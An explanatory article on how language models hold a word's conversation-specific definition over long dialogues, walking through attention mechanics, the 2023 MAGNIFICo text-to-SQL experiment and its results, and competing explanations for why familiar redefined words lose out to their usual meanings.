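# How well language models keep a definition given once in a long conversation

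## How a language model takes a word's meaning from a conversation

A local definition is a meaning that a speaker or a document gives a word for use within one conversation or text. Contracts contain many of them, offices and families make them up without noticing, and people now give them to AI assistants. A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns the usual meanings of words in training, from very large amounts of text. A local definition instead appears once, in the conversation, and the model's answers should fit it from then on.

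Suppose a user tells an assistant that "the clinic" will mean the Thursday review meeting. They spend the next hour discussing train tickets, a lunch and a report that needs cutting. Then the user writes, "move the clinic to three". The assistant should move Thursday's meeting to three o'clock, and the most obvious mistake would be to look for a doctor's appointment. The choice of word may matter as much as the hour of other talk. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues found in *MAGNIFICO* (2023) that long dialogues made models worse at using new meanings given to existing words, but hardly affected their use of made-up words.

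### A chat as one growing text

Language models process text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The model replaces each token in the text with its vector and computes only with vectors from then on.

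Before a language model replies in a chat, software joins all the messages so far into one sequence, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. The model then continues that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Software then adds the reply and the user's next message to the end, and the model processes the whole sequence again.

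OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". Its servers can store the transcript so that a programmer need not resend it, but the earlier tokens still count as input every time. Providers also cache some of the computation on earlier text. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this changes the price of those tokens, but they still take up space in the context window.

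When the user writes "move the clinic to three", the model receives the sentence defining "the clinic" as the Thursday review, an hour of unrelated talk and the request, in that order, as one long text. It has no other record of the definition. An assistant that seems to remember things from week to week also works this way. As Anthropic explains in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the assistant writes notes in one conversation, and the application inserts them as text at the start of a later one.

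The text has a maximum length, called the context window, which must hold both the conversation so far and the new reply. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens, which fits easily in the million-token windows of Anthropic's current models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with a window of only 2,048 tokens. At the same rate of speech, a definition would have fallen outside that window about ten minutes after it was given. The definition stays in the text word for word unless the conversation outgrows the window. The application may then discard the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction, and the definition may be lost or reworded.

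### What stays fixed

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these weights, which encode the usual meaning of "clinic", and they do not change during a chat. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of a user telling a model that it did a good job, which leaves its weights unchanged.

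In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues write a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights θ and context c. Anything that happens during use can affect later behaviour only by changing θ or c. Researchers are working on ways to update θ during use. Such updates take up no room in the context window, but they require a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can worsen performance on another. Changing c needs no training and affects the very next message, but the context must fit in the window. Deployed systems mostly rely on changing c. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) says that deployed agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, "largely remain static".

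Brown and colleagues used the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, with no update to its weights. In one of their tasks, which comes close to a local definition, they gave GPT-3 the meaning of a made-up word (to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast) and had it write a sentence using the word. GPT-3 could get the meaning only from the input. In the clinic case, the model must also take the meaning from the input, but its weights already hold a different meaning for the word.

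### How attention carries the definition forward

If the weights stay put, something has to bring the words "Thursday review meeting" to bear on a "clinic" that comes 12,000 tokens later. In nearly all current language models that is the job of attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. For every position in the text, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and the better the match, the more of the other position's value it brings in. In symbols:

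Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, stacked into tables. QKᵀ contains the dot product of each query with each key, which is the sum of the products of their matching components. The model divides each dot product by the square root of d_k, the number of components in a key, to keep the resulting scores from growing too large. For each query, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights. They are different from the model's own weights, and the model computes them afresh for each text. The output for each query is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

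In a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A simplified example, with invented numbers, reduces the conversation to three tokens: "meeting" from the definition, "lunch" from the hour of other talk, and "clinic" from the final request. The query for "clinic" is (2, 1, 1, 0), so d_k is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight |
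|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | (1, 3, 1, 2) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| "lunch" | (0, 1, −1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| "clinic" | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |

In this example, the values have two components, one for "work meeting" and one for "medical place". Real vectors have many more components, and few are so easy to interpret. "Meeting" has the value (1, 0), "lunch" (0, 0) and "clinic" (0, 1). The output is their weighted average, (0.84, 0.11), which mostly represents a work meeting. If the dot product for "meeting" had been 2 instead of 6, the output would have been (0.42, 0.42), an even split between the two meanings.

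Because the weights add up to one, each added token leaves less for the others. If the conversation goes on for another 10,000 irrelevant tokens that score 0, as "lunch" does, the weight on "meeting" drops from 0.84 to 0.002. If those tokens score −8 after the division, the weight is still 0.74. Under this formula, a definition can keep most of its weight through a long conversation or lose nearly all of it, depending on how poorly the keys of irrelevant tokens match the query.

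The key of "meeting" can match a query from a later "clinic" because each layer works on the output of the one below. In the sentence that gives the definition, "clinic" comes before "Thursday review meeting", and no position can draw on later ones, so that first "clinic" cannot take in its own new meaning. The position of "meeting" can take in "clinic", though. In a higher layer, its key can then reflect that this meeting has just been called the clinic, which allows the query from a later "clinic" to match it.

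A real model also runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, more than 9,000 in total, and the weight on "meeting" may be large in a few of them and close to zero in the rest. It is therefore imprecise to say that a model "pays attention" to a definition.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact account of how fixed weights can produce new behaviour. Consider one attention layer and the ordinary network layer after it, whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output at the late "clinic" when the definition is missing from the text, and a + δ the output when it is present. With the definition, the model computes W(a + δ). It would get the same result without the definition if somebody changed W by adding

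ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², so that ΔW times a is just Wδ. Of all the changes to W that have this effect, it is the smallest. The sentence about the Thursday review thus acts like a slight retraining that never takes place, differs from one token to the next, and ends when the sentence leaves the window. The identity holds for any text and any weights, even those of an untrained model, so it is no guarantee that the retraining is a good one.

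### Finding, preferring and applying

For "move the clinic to three" to come out right, three things have to happen.

Some of the model's attention heads must give enough weight to the tokens that define "clinic" for their content to reach a later use of the word, even after an hour of talk about trains and lunch. If that fails, the model, like someone who has just joined the conversation, could sensibly guess that "clinic" refers to a doctor's appointment.

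The model also has to prefer the definition to the usual meaning. Finding the definition is not enough, because a transformer adds the output of attention to the vector already at that position instead of replacing it. In the example above, if the late "clinic" starts out as (0, 1), purely medical, the sum is (0.84, 1.11). Both meanings are now present, and the usual one still has the larger value. Later layers have to favour the meeting sense. The influence of the usual meaning on an answer that should follow the local definition is called interference. A model can reply correctly even when interference makes some wrong continuation more probable than it should be.

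The model also shouldn't suppress the word's usual meaning altogether. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which is concerned with legal texts and technical documents as well as chats, requires a model to use the stipulated meaning where the definition applies and keep its ordinary knowledge of the word for everything else. If the same user mentions a child with a broken tooth and asks for a clinic that opens on Saturdays, the model should take "clinic" in its usual sense rather than as the Thursday review.

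Lastly, the model has to apply the definition in what it writes or does. The calendar entry is probably called "Review", so the model has to search for that instead of "clinic". It has to take "three" to mean three o'clock on Thursday, whatever today is. If it writes to the other participants, it should call the meeting by the name they know, since the user never told them about "the clinic". A model might restate the definition perfectly on request and still get one of these wrong. The start of a reply matters too, because the model produces one token at a time and each token becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. The model writes the rest of the reply with the right meaning in the recent text if it opens with "I've moved the Thursday review", but with the wrong meaning there if it opens with "Which doctor".

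To use a definition given in a conversation, a model must find it, prefer it to the word's usual meaning, and apply it. The network has no separate part for each of these, and its layers may do all three at once. The distinction matters because the failures have different remedies, though a wrong answer alone seldom shows which failure occurred. Repeating the definition just before the request should help a model that could not find it, but may do little for one that found it and still used the word's usual meaning.

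### Familiar words and invented words

"Clinic" is a familiar word that the user gave a local definition. The user could instead have invented a word with no prior meaning and told the assistant that "the flimmock" is the Thursday review.

Most language models split text into tokens by a method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. The method uses a fixed list of character sequences, with long ones for common words and short ones that combine to spell everything else. John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* uses the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes "trumpet" one token and "flugelhorn" four. In an English word list, Cook found 6,015 words that are single tokens, the most common in the language, and 37,012 that take two. A common word therefore tends to be a single token, with a vector that training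 has shaped over many uses. "Flimmock" is split into several tokens, and although each has associations of its own, the model has learned no meaning for the whole word.

An invented word has almost no existing meaning to compete with the definition. A familiar word does, though its existing meaning can also help. Patel and colleagues call a familiar word "plausible" if a speaker might reasonably choose it for the new meaning. "Clinic" is a fairly plausible name for the meeting, since people hold clinics on tax returns and golf swings as well as medical problems. Calling the same meeting "the holiday" would ask more of the model, because the word's usual meaning is further from the new one.

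Assistants also fail differently on the two kinds of word. An assistant that has lost track of what "the flimmock" means has no other meaning to fall back on and will probably have to ask. If it has lost track of what the user meant by "the clinic", it can keep writing fluently about the wrong appointment, and the user may not notice until later.

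## The 2023 experiment on definitions inside long dialogues

Patel and colleagues tested local definitions by having models turn English questions into SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A computer can check each answer by running the model's query and comparing the result with the correct one, so nobody has to judge from the wording of a reply whether the model understood a word in the right sense. Models in 2023 were already fairly good at SQL, which made it more likely that a wrong query came from trouble with the definition.

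The test set, MAGNIFICo, uses 24 new meanings, 18 for single words and six for phrases. They fall into four groups, with one example of each here:

| Group | New meaning | Word that stands for it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | the lowest value | "baseline" |
| Operations that need a query inside a query | the most frequent value | "prevalent" |
| Filters on particular values | courses worth four credits | "heavy" |
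| Calculations on columns | end date minus start date | "tenure" |

A model cannot apply some of these meanings just by replacing one expression with another. To list the students "with the prevalent major", it must write an inner query that counts the students in each major and selects the largest, and an outer query that lists the students in that major. Counting the students who do not have the prevalent last name requires quite different SQL, although the definition of "prevalent" is the same.

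Patel and colleagues built 1,523 questions from Spider, a public collection of database questions with their queries. Where Spider already had suitable questions, such as ones about the lowest value in a column, a program inserted the new word. For other meanings, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, rephrased an existing question to include the word. Where Spider had few or no suitable questions, the researchers generated them from templates. At least one of the four authors checked each question by hand.

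### From a question to a query

One of the 18 single words is "overpaid", which in these questions means earning more than 30,000. A question in the set reads "Display information on those overpaid employees who joined after 1st April, 1995". The correct query is:

`SELECT * FROM employees WHERE salary > 30000 AND hire_date > '1995-04-01'`

"Display information" becomes `SELECT *`, which selects every column. "Employees" names the table, and the date of joining becomes the condition on `hire_date`. A model can work out all of this from the question and the database layout, and only `salary > 30000` depends on the local definition.

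The database also has a table of minimum and maximum salaries for each job, such as 20,000 to 40,000 for presidents and 3,000 to 6,000 for administration assistants. A model that took "overpaid" in its usual sense could sensibly look for people who earn more than the maximum for their job. That query would run without an error message, but it would list an assistant on 7,000, whom the local definition excludes, and leave out a president on 35,000, whom it includes.

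Comparing results can miss errors, because a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. If everyone who joined after April 1995 earned more than 30,000, a model could ignore the word "overpaid" and still pass. Patel and colleagues therefore added rows to the tables to catch such cases.

### Kinds of word and the scoring formula

The researchers prepared three kinds of word for each of the 18 single-word meanings. For people earning more than 30,000, the plausible word is "overpaid". The second kind, which the researchers call a foreign word, is a random jumble of letters. The third is an adversarial word, whose usual meaning conflicts with the new one, as "underpaid" would in this example.

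Every question also has a base version, which spells out the meaning and contains no special word. For the example above, it would ask about employees with a salary of more than 30,000. A model that cannot write the query even then has a problem with SQL, and its failure on "overpaid" is poor evidence about definitions. Patel and colleagues therefore scored each model against its own results on the base versions:

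Relative performance = min(EX_NI / EX_base, 1) × 100

EX_NI (NI stands for "novel interpretation") is the share of questions with the new word for which the model's query returns the right result. EX_base is the same share for the base versions. A model that gets 70% of the base versions right and 56% of the questions with "overpaid" has a relative performance of 80. The formula caps the score at 100 if the model does better with the new word than without it. The researchers left out any meaning for which a model got fewer than 5% of the base versions right, since dividing by such a small number would make the score erratic.

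The ratio also cancels out some flaws in the questions. One of the phrases, "biking association compliant", stands for bicycle stations with more than 19 docks, but the printed query also accepts stations with exactly 19. A model that followed the definition exactly could fail, though it would presumably fail on the base version too.

### Results with the definition next to the question

In the simplest test, the prompt gave the structure of the tables with three sample rows from each, then a one-line definition, then the question. For "overpaid", the definition was "The word 'overpay' refers to those with salary more than 30000". In another version, five questions with their correct queries replaced the definition.

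The main experiments covered 11 models, one of which wrote SQL so badly that the researchers dropped it from most tests. Most of the others could use a new meaning after reading one sentence about it. The best were GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT, and LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. The smallest LLaMA model did badly when given a definition, but every model did well when given five examples. Models with extra training in following instructions did better than the versions without it, often by a wide margin. Such training does not teach new word meanings, and Patel and colleagues did not explain why it helped.

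StarCoder, an open model for writing code, did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo on phrases. Two small models from MosaicML did badly on phrases, though they had done well on single words.

Scores also fell as a word's usual meaning got further from its new one, so models scored highest on plausible words, lower on invented ones and lowest on adversarial ones. The researchers wrote in the abstract that models needed to improve at "interpreting unfamiliar words".

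### Results with the definition in a long dialogue

For the dialogue test, Patel and colleagues picked eight of the meanings, drawn from all four groups and covering 583 questions. GPT-4 wrote 125 dialogues, each at least 2,000 tokens long, in which two users of a database discuss it. For "overpaid", the researchers told GPT-4 to write 20 turns. Near the start, one user had to remark that some people are overpaid and, when the other asked, explain casually that this means anyone paid more than 30,000. The researchers read all the dialogues to check them.

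The paper's appendix shows the beginning and end of one dialogue. The first user asks which employees the second would consider overpaid. The second replies that this is subjective, but that "for the sake of this conversation" it can mean anyone who earns more than 30,000. More than 2,000 words about the database follow, which would take about 13 minutes to say aloud. The first user then describes the structure of the tables and asks for all the information about overpaid employees hired before 2 April 1995. The prompt ends with SELECT, the first word of the second user's answer, and the model has to write the rest of the query.

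The researchers ran this test on StarCoder and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could handle more than 2,000 tokens of text. The scores are relative performance, and the familiar words are all plausible.

| Model | Kind of word | One-line definition | Definition in dialogue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | Familiar | 79.40 | 68.91 | −10.49 |
| StarCoder | Invented | 80.74 | 80.55 | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Familiar | 91.46 | 84.87 | −6.59 |
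| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Invented | 85.95 | 87.63 | +1.68 |

StarCoder's score fell 10.49 points for familiar words and 0.19 points for invented words, a difference of 10.3 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 6.59 points for familiar words and rose 1.68 points for invented words, a difference of about 8.3 points.

This gap is harder to explain than the drop itself. The drop could come from long dialogues making any query harder to write, or from a model built for program code handling conversation poorly, but either problem should have lowered the scores for invented words too. Patel and colleagues suggested that a model may make little use of a definition when the word it defines looks normal.

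Even when the definition was far back in a dialogue, GPT-3.5-Turbo did about 85% as well with familiar words as it did when the question spelled out the meaning. Patel and colleagues called the models' ability to pick up meanings from long conversations surprisingly robust.

### Why the two findings about invented words are compatible

Invented words were harder than plausible ones overall, but only the invented words kept their scores in the dialogues. These results are consistent because the first compares scores when the definition or the examples come shortly before the question, while the second measures how scores change when the definition is much further away.

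GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 5.5 points higher on familiar words than on invented ones when given a one-line definition, but 2.8 points lower when given a dialogue. On these eight meanings, StarCoder scored 1.3 points lower on familiar words even with the one-line definition, and the gap grew to 11.6 points with a dialogue.

A plausible word probably helps at first because its ordinary meaning overlaps with the new one. "Overpaid" already suggests a high salary, so the model needs only the figure of 30,000 from the definition. With a jumble of letters, the model has to get the whole meaning from the definition. After a long dialogue, the ordinary meaning of a plausible word can mislead a model that doesn't use the definition.

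### Whether the dialogues differed only in the word

The comparison is fair only if the dialogues with familiar and invented words were otherwise alike. The paper includes the instructions used to produce a dialogue about "overpaid", but does not explain how the researchers made the dialogues for invented words. They may have replaced the familiar word with an invented one in a finished dialogue, or had GPT-4 write a new dialogue.

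Patel and colleagues seem more likely to have made the dialogues by replacing words. They mention that a program can swap the words in their questions automatically. In the public code repository for *Evaluating the In-Context Learning Ability of Large Language Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023), the person running the test can set the kind of word, and invented words are labelled "nonsense". Neither fact establishes how the team made the dialogues. According to the repository's guide, it contains all the data they created, so it should be possible to compare the dialogues directly.

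Each method would have its own problem. If the researchers replaced the word, the dialogue in the appendix would have one person ask which employees count as some jumble of letters, and the other reply that this is subjective. Such an odd exchange might make the definition easier for a model to pick up. If GPT-4 wrote new dialogues, it may have explained an unknown word more fully than a known one, as a person would. Some of the gap would then come from the invented words having better definitions.

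Uses of "overpaid" in its usual sense after the definition are unlikely to have caused the drop. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make "no mention of overpaid" in the rest of the conversation. In the printed dialogue, the first user asks who is overpaid, in the usual sense, just before the second user defines the word. The instructions had assigned the definition to the first user, so GPT-4 did not follow them exactly. But the researchers checked the dialogues, and a later "overpaid" would have been easy to spot. General talk about pay is harder to rule out as a cause, since the conversation stayed on the same database.

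The one-line definition and the dialogue also differ in more than distance. The one-line version is a plain statement, while the definition in the printed dialogue is a casual remark that begins by calling the matter subjective. The structure of the tables comes before the one-line definition but after the dialogue. These changes affect both kinds of word, so they could produce the gap only if they matter more for one kind than the other. That is possible, because "that's subjective" could lead a reader to fall back on a general idea of overpaid people, but a reader has no general idea of a jumble of letters.

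The set-up also differs from ordinary use of a personal assistant, which has to follow a definition that somebody else gave. In the printed example, the model completes the answer of the second user, who gave the definition.

### The effect of position

Patel and colleagues also varied where the definition appeared. In one test, they put the one-line definition at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. In another, they moved the turns containing the definition to the beginning, middle or end of the dialogue. Both models did better the later the definition came. The effect was much larger in StarCoder, but the researchers considered the difference in GPT-3.5-Turbo large enough to count as a preference for later text.

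Moving the definition within a dialogue tests the effect of distance more cleanly than comparing a dialogue with a single line, because mainly the definition's position changes. Models do worse with an early definition than with a late one, and the presence of 2,000 tokens of conversation alone cannot explain this because both cases include them.

In the main dialogue test, the definition came near the start, the least favourable position. If models generally favoured recent text, the scores for invented words should have fallen too, but they hardly changed. Position may matter mostly for familiar words, or the dialogues may have compensated for the distance, for instance by explaining the invented words more fully.

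### Two definitions at once

A request can depend on more than one local definition. "Move the clinic to the attic" depends on two if the user has given "clinic" a special meaning and calls a meeting room "the attic". Patel and colleagues combined pairs of meanings into 94 questions and wrote each question in four versions, one each with plausible, invented and adversarial words for the meanings, and one with the meanings spelled out.

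These questions involved no dialogue, and the definitions or examples came in the same short prompt as the question. Every model still did worse on them than on questions with a single new meaning. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best, well ahead of StarCoder, and the other models had almost no success.

Some loss is inevitable with two definitions, since a model has two chances to go wrong. If a model scored 85 with either definition alone and the failures were independent, it would score about 72 with both (0.85 × 0.85). Independent failures cannot explain the result for LLaMA-30B, which was one of the two best models with a single definition but failed almost completely with two. Combining definitions must itself be difficult. Results for invented words also depended on how the prompt taught them. Patel and colleagues concluded that models had more difficulty combining two words after seeing each in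 separate examples than after reading a description of both.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The researchers gave no confidence intervals for the dialogue results, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could matter. Suppose GPT-3.5-Turbo got 70% of the 583 base questions right, a figure chosen only for illustration. The gap of 8.3 points then comes to about 34 questions. If each of the model's four scores came from a separate random sample of 583 questions, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far chance alone would typically shift it) would be nearly 6 points. The real standard error is probably smaller, because the same questions were used in each condition with only the word or the prompt changed.

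But the 583 questions share only eight definitions. If the overall score is a plain average over the eight, a fall from 80 to zero on one familiar word would lower it by 10 points, which is nearly all of StarCoder's drop. Scores for each word would show whether the loss was spread across the eight or came from one or two of them. The shared pattern in both models is only partly reassuring, because they answered the same questions after the same dialogues, and any quirk in that material would affect both.

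The test was also narrow. All the questions were about databases, so Patel and colleagues called their study exploratory and said that other tasks should be tried. They had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which gives one query per question and doesn't show how close the model came to writing a different one. The final query could therefore stay the same even if the definition had lost much of its influence during the dialogue, or change after a very small loss if the choice was already close. Both models are now obsolete, and a dialogue considered long in 2023 would fill a tiny part of a current context window.

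The dialogue test had no adversarial words, so it cannot show whether the loss is greater when the usual meaning is further from the new one. The researchers also did not ask the models what "overpaid" meant before asking for the query, so a wrong query does not show whether the model had lost the definition.

The researchers also did not measure attention, although their suggested explanation mentions it. They could not have measured it in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ran on OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI did not give outsiders access to the model's attention weights. But StarCoder, which had the larger drop, ran on their own equipment, so they could have compared its attention weights on definitions of familiar and invented words.

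## Four explanations of the result

Patel and colleagues, in one sentence of their paper, attribute their result to the model paying too little attention to the definitions of familiar words. Researchers working on related problems have proposed three other explanations that could account for it. The word's usual meaning may compete with the given definition, distance and later conversation may weaken the definition's effect, or the model may know the definition but fail to use it.

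### Too little attention to a normal-looking word

Patel and colleagues wrote that models possibly "do not pay much attention" to the part of the conversation that defines a familiar word, because it seems more normal than the same passage with an invented word. They proposed no mechanism, but the way models are trained suggests one. Models learn to predict the next token in ordinary text, where earlier text seldom changes the meaning of a common word such as "clinic", so looking back for a definition would rarely improve the prediction. For an unfamiliar string, such as a character's name in a novel, the earlier text is often the only source of information. Training would then favour attention heads that attend more strongly to earlier text for unfamiliar words than for common ones.

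The model could fail to find the definition in two ways. While it processes the definition, the position of "meeting" may take in too little from "clinic" for a later "clinic" to match it. Or the definition may be well encoded, but the later "clinic" may produce a query that doesn't search for it. If the user asks, "What did I say the clinic was?", the model should have trouble answering in the first case but may succeed in the second, because the question itself prompts a search.

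This explanation also accounts for the good scores with a one-line definition. A line that begins "The word 'overpay' refers to" is obviously a definition, whatever the word. A casual remark mid-chat about who counts as overpaid looks like any other remark, and a jumble of letters in place of the word may be the main thing that would make it stand out. If so, models should have some trouble with a casual definition even in a short chat.

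Patel and colleagues may have used "attention" literally, to mean attention weights, which researchers can measure in an open model, or loosely, to mean only that the models somehow overlook the passage. The literal version is easier to test.

### Competition from the usual meaning

A model can also find the definition and still follow the word's usual meaning. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. One winning entry redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but everything the model learned about π in training favours 3. McKenzie and colleagues attribute such errors to a conflict between the information in the model's weights and the information in the prompt. The task was based on the hypothesis that larger models are more confident in the usual meanings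 of symbols and words, which makes those meanings harder to override. Since the redefinition is only a few words away, the model can hardly have lost it, but it fails to prefer it to the usual meaning.

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) hold the same view about logic circuits, where an exam question may define a gate marked "NAND" to behave like an AND gate. They call the error semantic override and describe the missing ability as "local unlearning" of what the model knows. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* requires only that the usual meaning not influence an answer where the definition applies.

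The same paper suggests why a sensible way of handling evidence might go wrong here. It draws on an account by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths (2025) of how a reasoner with limited computing power updates its beliefs. Such a reasoner keeps its prior expectations at full strength but discounts new evidence. For two possible meanings of a word, this gives

odds after = odds before × Lᵝ

Here L is how strongly the definition favours the new meaning, and β is the weight the reasoner gives that evidence, where 1 is full weight and less than 1 is a discount. As an invented example, suppose the medical sense of "clinic" starts out 20 times as likely as the Thursday review, and the definition favours the review by 1,000 to 1. If β is 1, the review ends up 50 times as likely as the medical sense, a probability of 98%. If β is 0.5, the definition favours the review by only about 32 to 1, and the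 probability of the review is 61%. For "the flimmock", which starts at even odds, the same discount lowers the probability of the new meaning only from 99.9% to 97%.

Discounting is reasonable when the evidence is doubtful, but a user who announces what "the clinic" will mean is deciding its meaning, so there is no evidence to weigh. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* claims only that a system that computed in this way would show this kind of interference, not that language models compute this way.

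McKenzie and colleagues and Thota and colleagues both developed the idea for short prompts, and it cannot by itself explain a loss that appears in long dialogues. The usual meaning of "overpaid" is just as strong one line after the definition as it is 2,000 tokens later, so something else must weaken the definition in between.

### Distance and later talk

A long conversation could make a model drift from a definition even if nobody contradicts it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied system prompts, which are instructions placed at the start of a chat, such as "Always reply in French". They hypothesise that the instruction loses influence as the chat goes on because its share of the attention weights shrinks, an effect they call attention decay. They also offer a mathematical argument that the other speaker's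 words weaken the instruction more than the model's own replies do, because the replies tend to stay within a narrow range of vectors set by the earlier text.

Later tokens can take attention weight away from a definition, but they can also absorb its content and pass it on. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves that passing it on cannot rescue it indefinitely. For a transformer with L layers, the difference that P early tokens make to the model's internal state after t more tokens is at most of the order of

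P(log t)ᴸ⁻¹ / t

which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The main condition is that attention scores stay within fixed limits. The proof also treats the later text as given, so it leaves out a definition's influence through what the model itself writes. And for trained models the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths Xiang measured. It supports the claim that an early definition must eventually fade, but not that it fades within an hour of conversation.

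Length alone should affect the familiar word "clinic" and the invented word "flimmock" equally, but Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why it might not in *Harnessing the Unseen*. They argue that models rely more on knowledge stored in their weights as the text gets longer, even when the text contradicts it. In one of their examples, the text is about a speed skater named Wang Nan, but the model has learned about a table tennis player of the same name. As the text loses influence, the model can fall back on what it learned about the table tennis player, whereas it would have no such knowledge of an invented name. Fu and colleagues proposed this for facts rather than definitions, but the extension is small, since a name with a famous bearer is much like a word with a usual meaning.

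The content of the conversation after a definition may matter more than its length. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, suggest that models treat a redefinition as evidence of what a word means, which later sentences can revise. They compare this to a conversation in which somebody says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener may reasonably reconsider the first request, although nobody has withdrawn it. Likewise, a user who defines "the clinic" as a meeting and later mentions that their daughter is at the clinic until four has given some reason to think the special meaning has lapsed. On this explanation, a model that reverts to the medical sense has retrieved the definition but gives more weight to the later context. That would be a mistake if the user meant the definition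 to last, though a person might make it too.

Goworek and Dubossarsky studied redefined words, but with only one sentence between the definition and the word's later use, rather than a long dialogue. Their idea is also an imperfect fit for the 2023 experiment, because general talk about pay would have to be enough to bring back the usual sense of "overpaid".

An assistant's own earlier replies can also mislead it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) uses "attention pollution" for cases in which earlier errors or distracting content interfere with later replies, and lists it separately from useful information being diluted as the history grows. If an assistant replies about a doctor's appointment, it adds the wrong sense of "clinic" to the text it will read before its next reply.

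### Knowing the definition and not using it

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) study models that can repeat a rule when asked but have stopped following it. They call this State Integrity Collapse, and argue that "accessibility is not sufficient for control". One of their rules is to answer in exactly three bullet points. The user then asks questions that invite long answers, such as the pros and cons of several approaches. When the user asks the model to restate the rule, that is its only task, and the question refers to the rule directly. In ordinary use, the model has to write a good answer and follow the rule at the same time, and the request doesn't mention the rule.

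Other researchers have described the same gap in different terms. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), which deals with briefs for generating ideas, calls it "knows-but-violates". *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) treats lapses in following formatting instructions as failures of prospective memory, psychologists' term for remembering to do something at the right moment, such as posting a letter on the way home.

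All three concern instructions rather than word meanings, and extending them to definitions is a large step here. A rule about bullet points applies to every answer, but nothing in a later request is a reminder of it. A definition applies only when the word appears, and the word itself can be a reminder. Some words are better reminders than others. Nobody can act on "move the flimmock to three" without working out what the flimmock is, while "move the clinic to three" makes sense without any definition. Models could therefore fail to apply a definition more often when the word is familiar.

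The explanation that a model can recall a definition but fail to apply it is hard to distinguish from the others. If "clinic" does not remind the model of the definition, that is much the same as the attention query from a later "clinic" failing to match the definition, which is one form of the attention explanation. Interference can also leave recall intact, because "What did I say the clinic meant?" hardly allows a medical answer, whereas a request to move the clinic does. Mistakes with invented words are better evidence of a failure to apply the definition, because these words have no usual meaning to mislead the model. An example is an assistant that can explain what the flimmock is but searches the calendar for "flimmock" instead of "Review".

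### Combinations and predictions

Most of these explanations can be true together, since they concern different steps. Interference and distance are the two that most need combining. Together they predict that the loss grows in a long dialogue, which interference alone doesn't explain, and that invented words are largely unaffected, as in 2023, which distance alone doesn't explain. If a long dialogue lowered β from 1 to 0.5 in the example above, the probability of the right meaning would fall by 37 points for "clinic" and by only 3 for "flimmock", even if the model gave both definitions equal attention. The combination is therefore a serious alternative to the explanation by Patel and colleagues, which requires a difference in how well the model finds the two definitions.

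The table lists what each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies. The predictions assume that the user gives the definition once, in passing. Distance and later talk are listed separately because they predict different results.

| | Too little attention | Interference | Distance | Later talk | Failure to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step that fails | Finding | Preferring | Finding | Preferring | Applying |
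| Familiar word, short dialogue | Some errors | Some errors | Few errors | Few errors, unless later talk favours the usual sense | Few errors |
| Familiar word, long dialogue | More errors, as more text competes | No more errors than in a short one | More errors | Depends on what people say, not how much | More errors |
| Invented word, short dialogue | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors |
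| Invented word, long dialogue | Few errors | Few errors | More errors | Few errors, unless somebody uses the word differently | More errors, unless the odd word acts as a reminder |
| Request to restate the definition | Often fails for familiar words | Succeeds | Fails more often as the dialogue grows | Succeeds | Succeeds |
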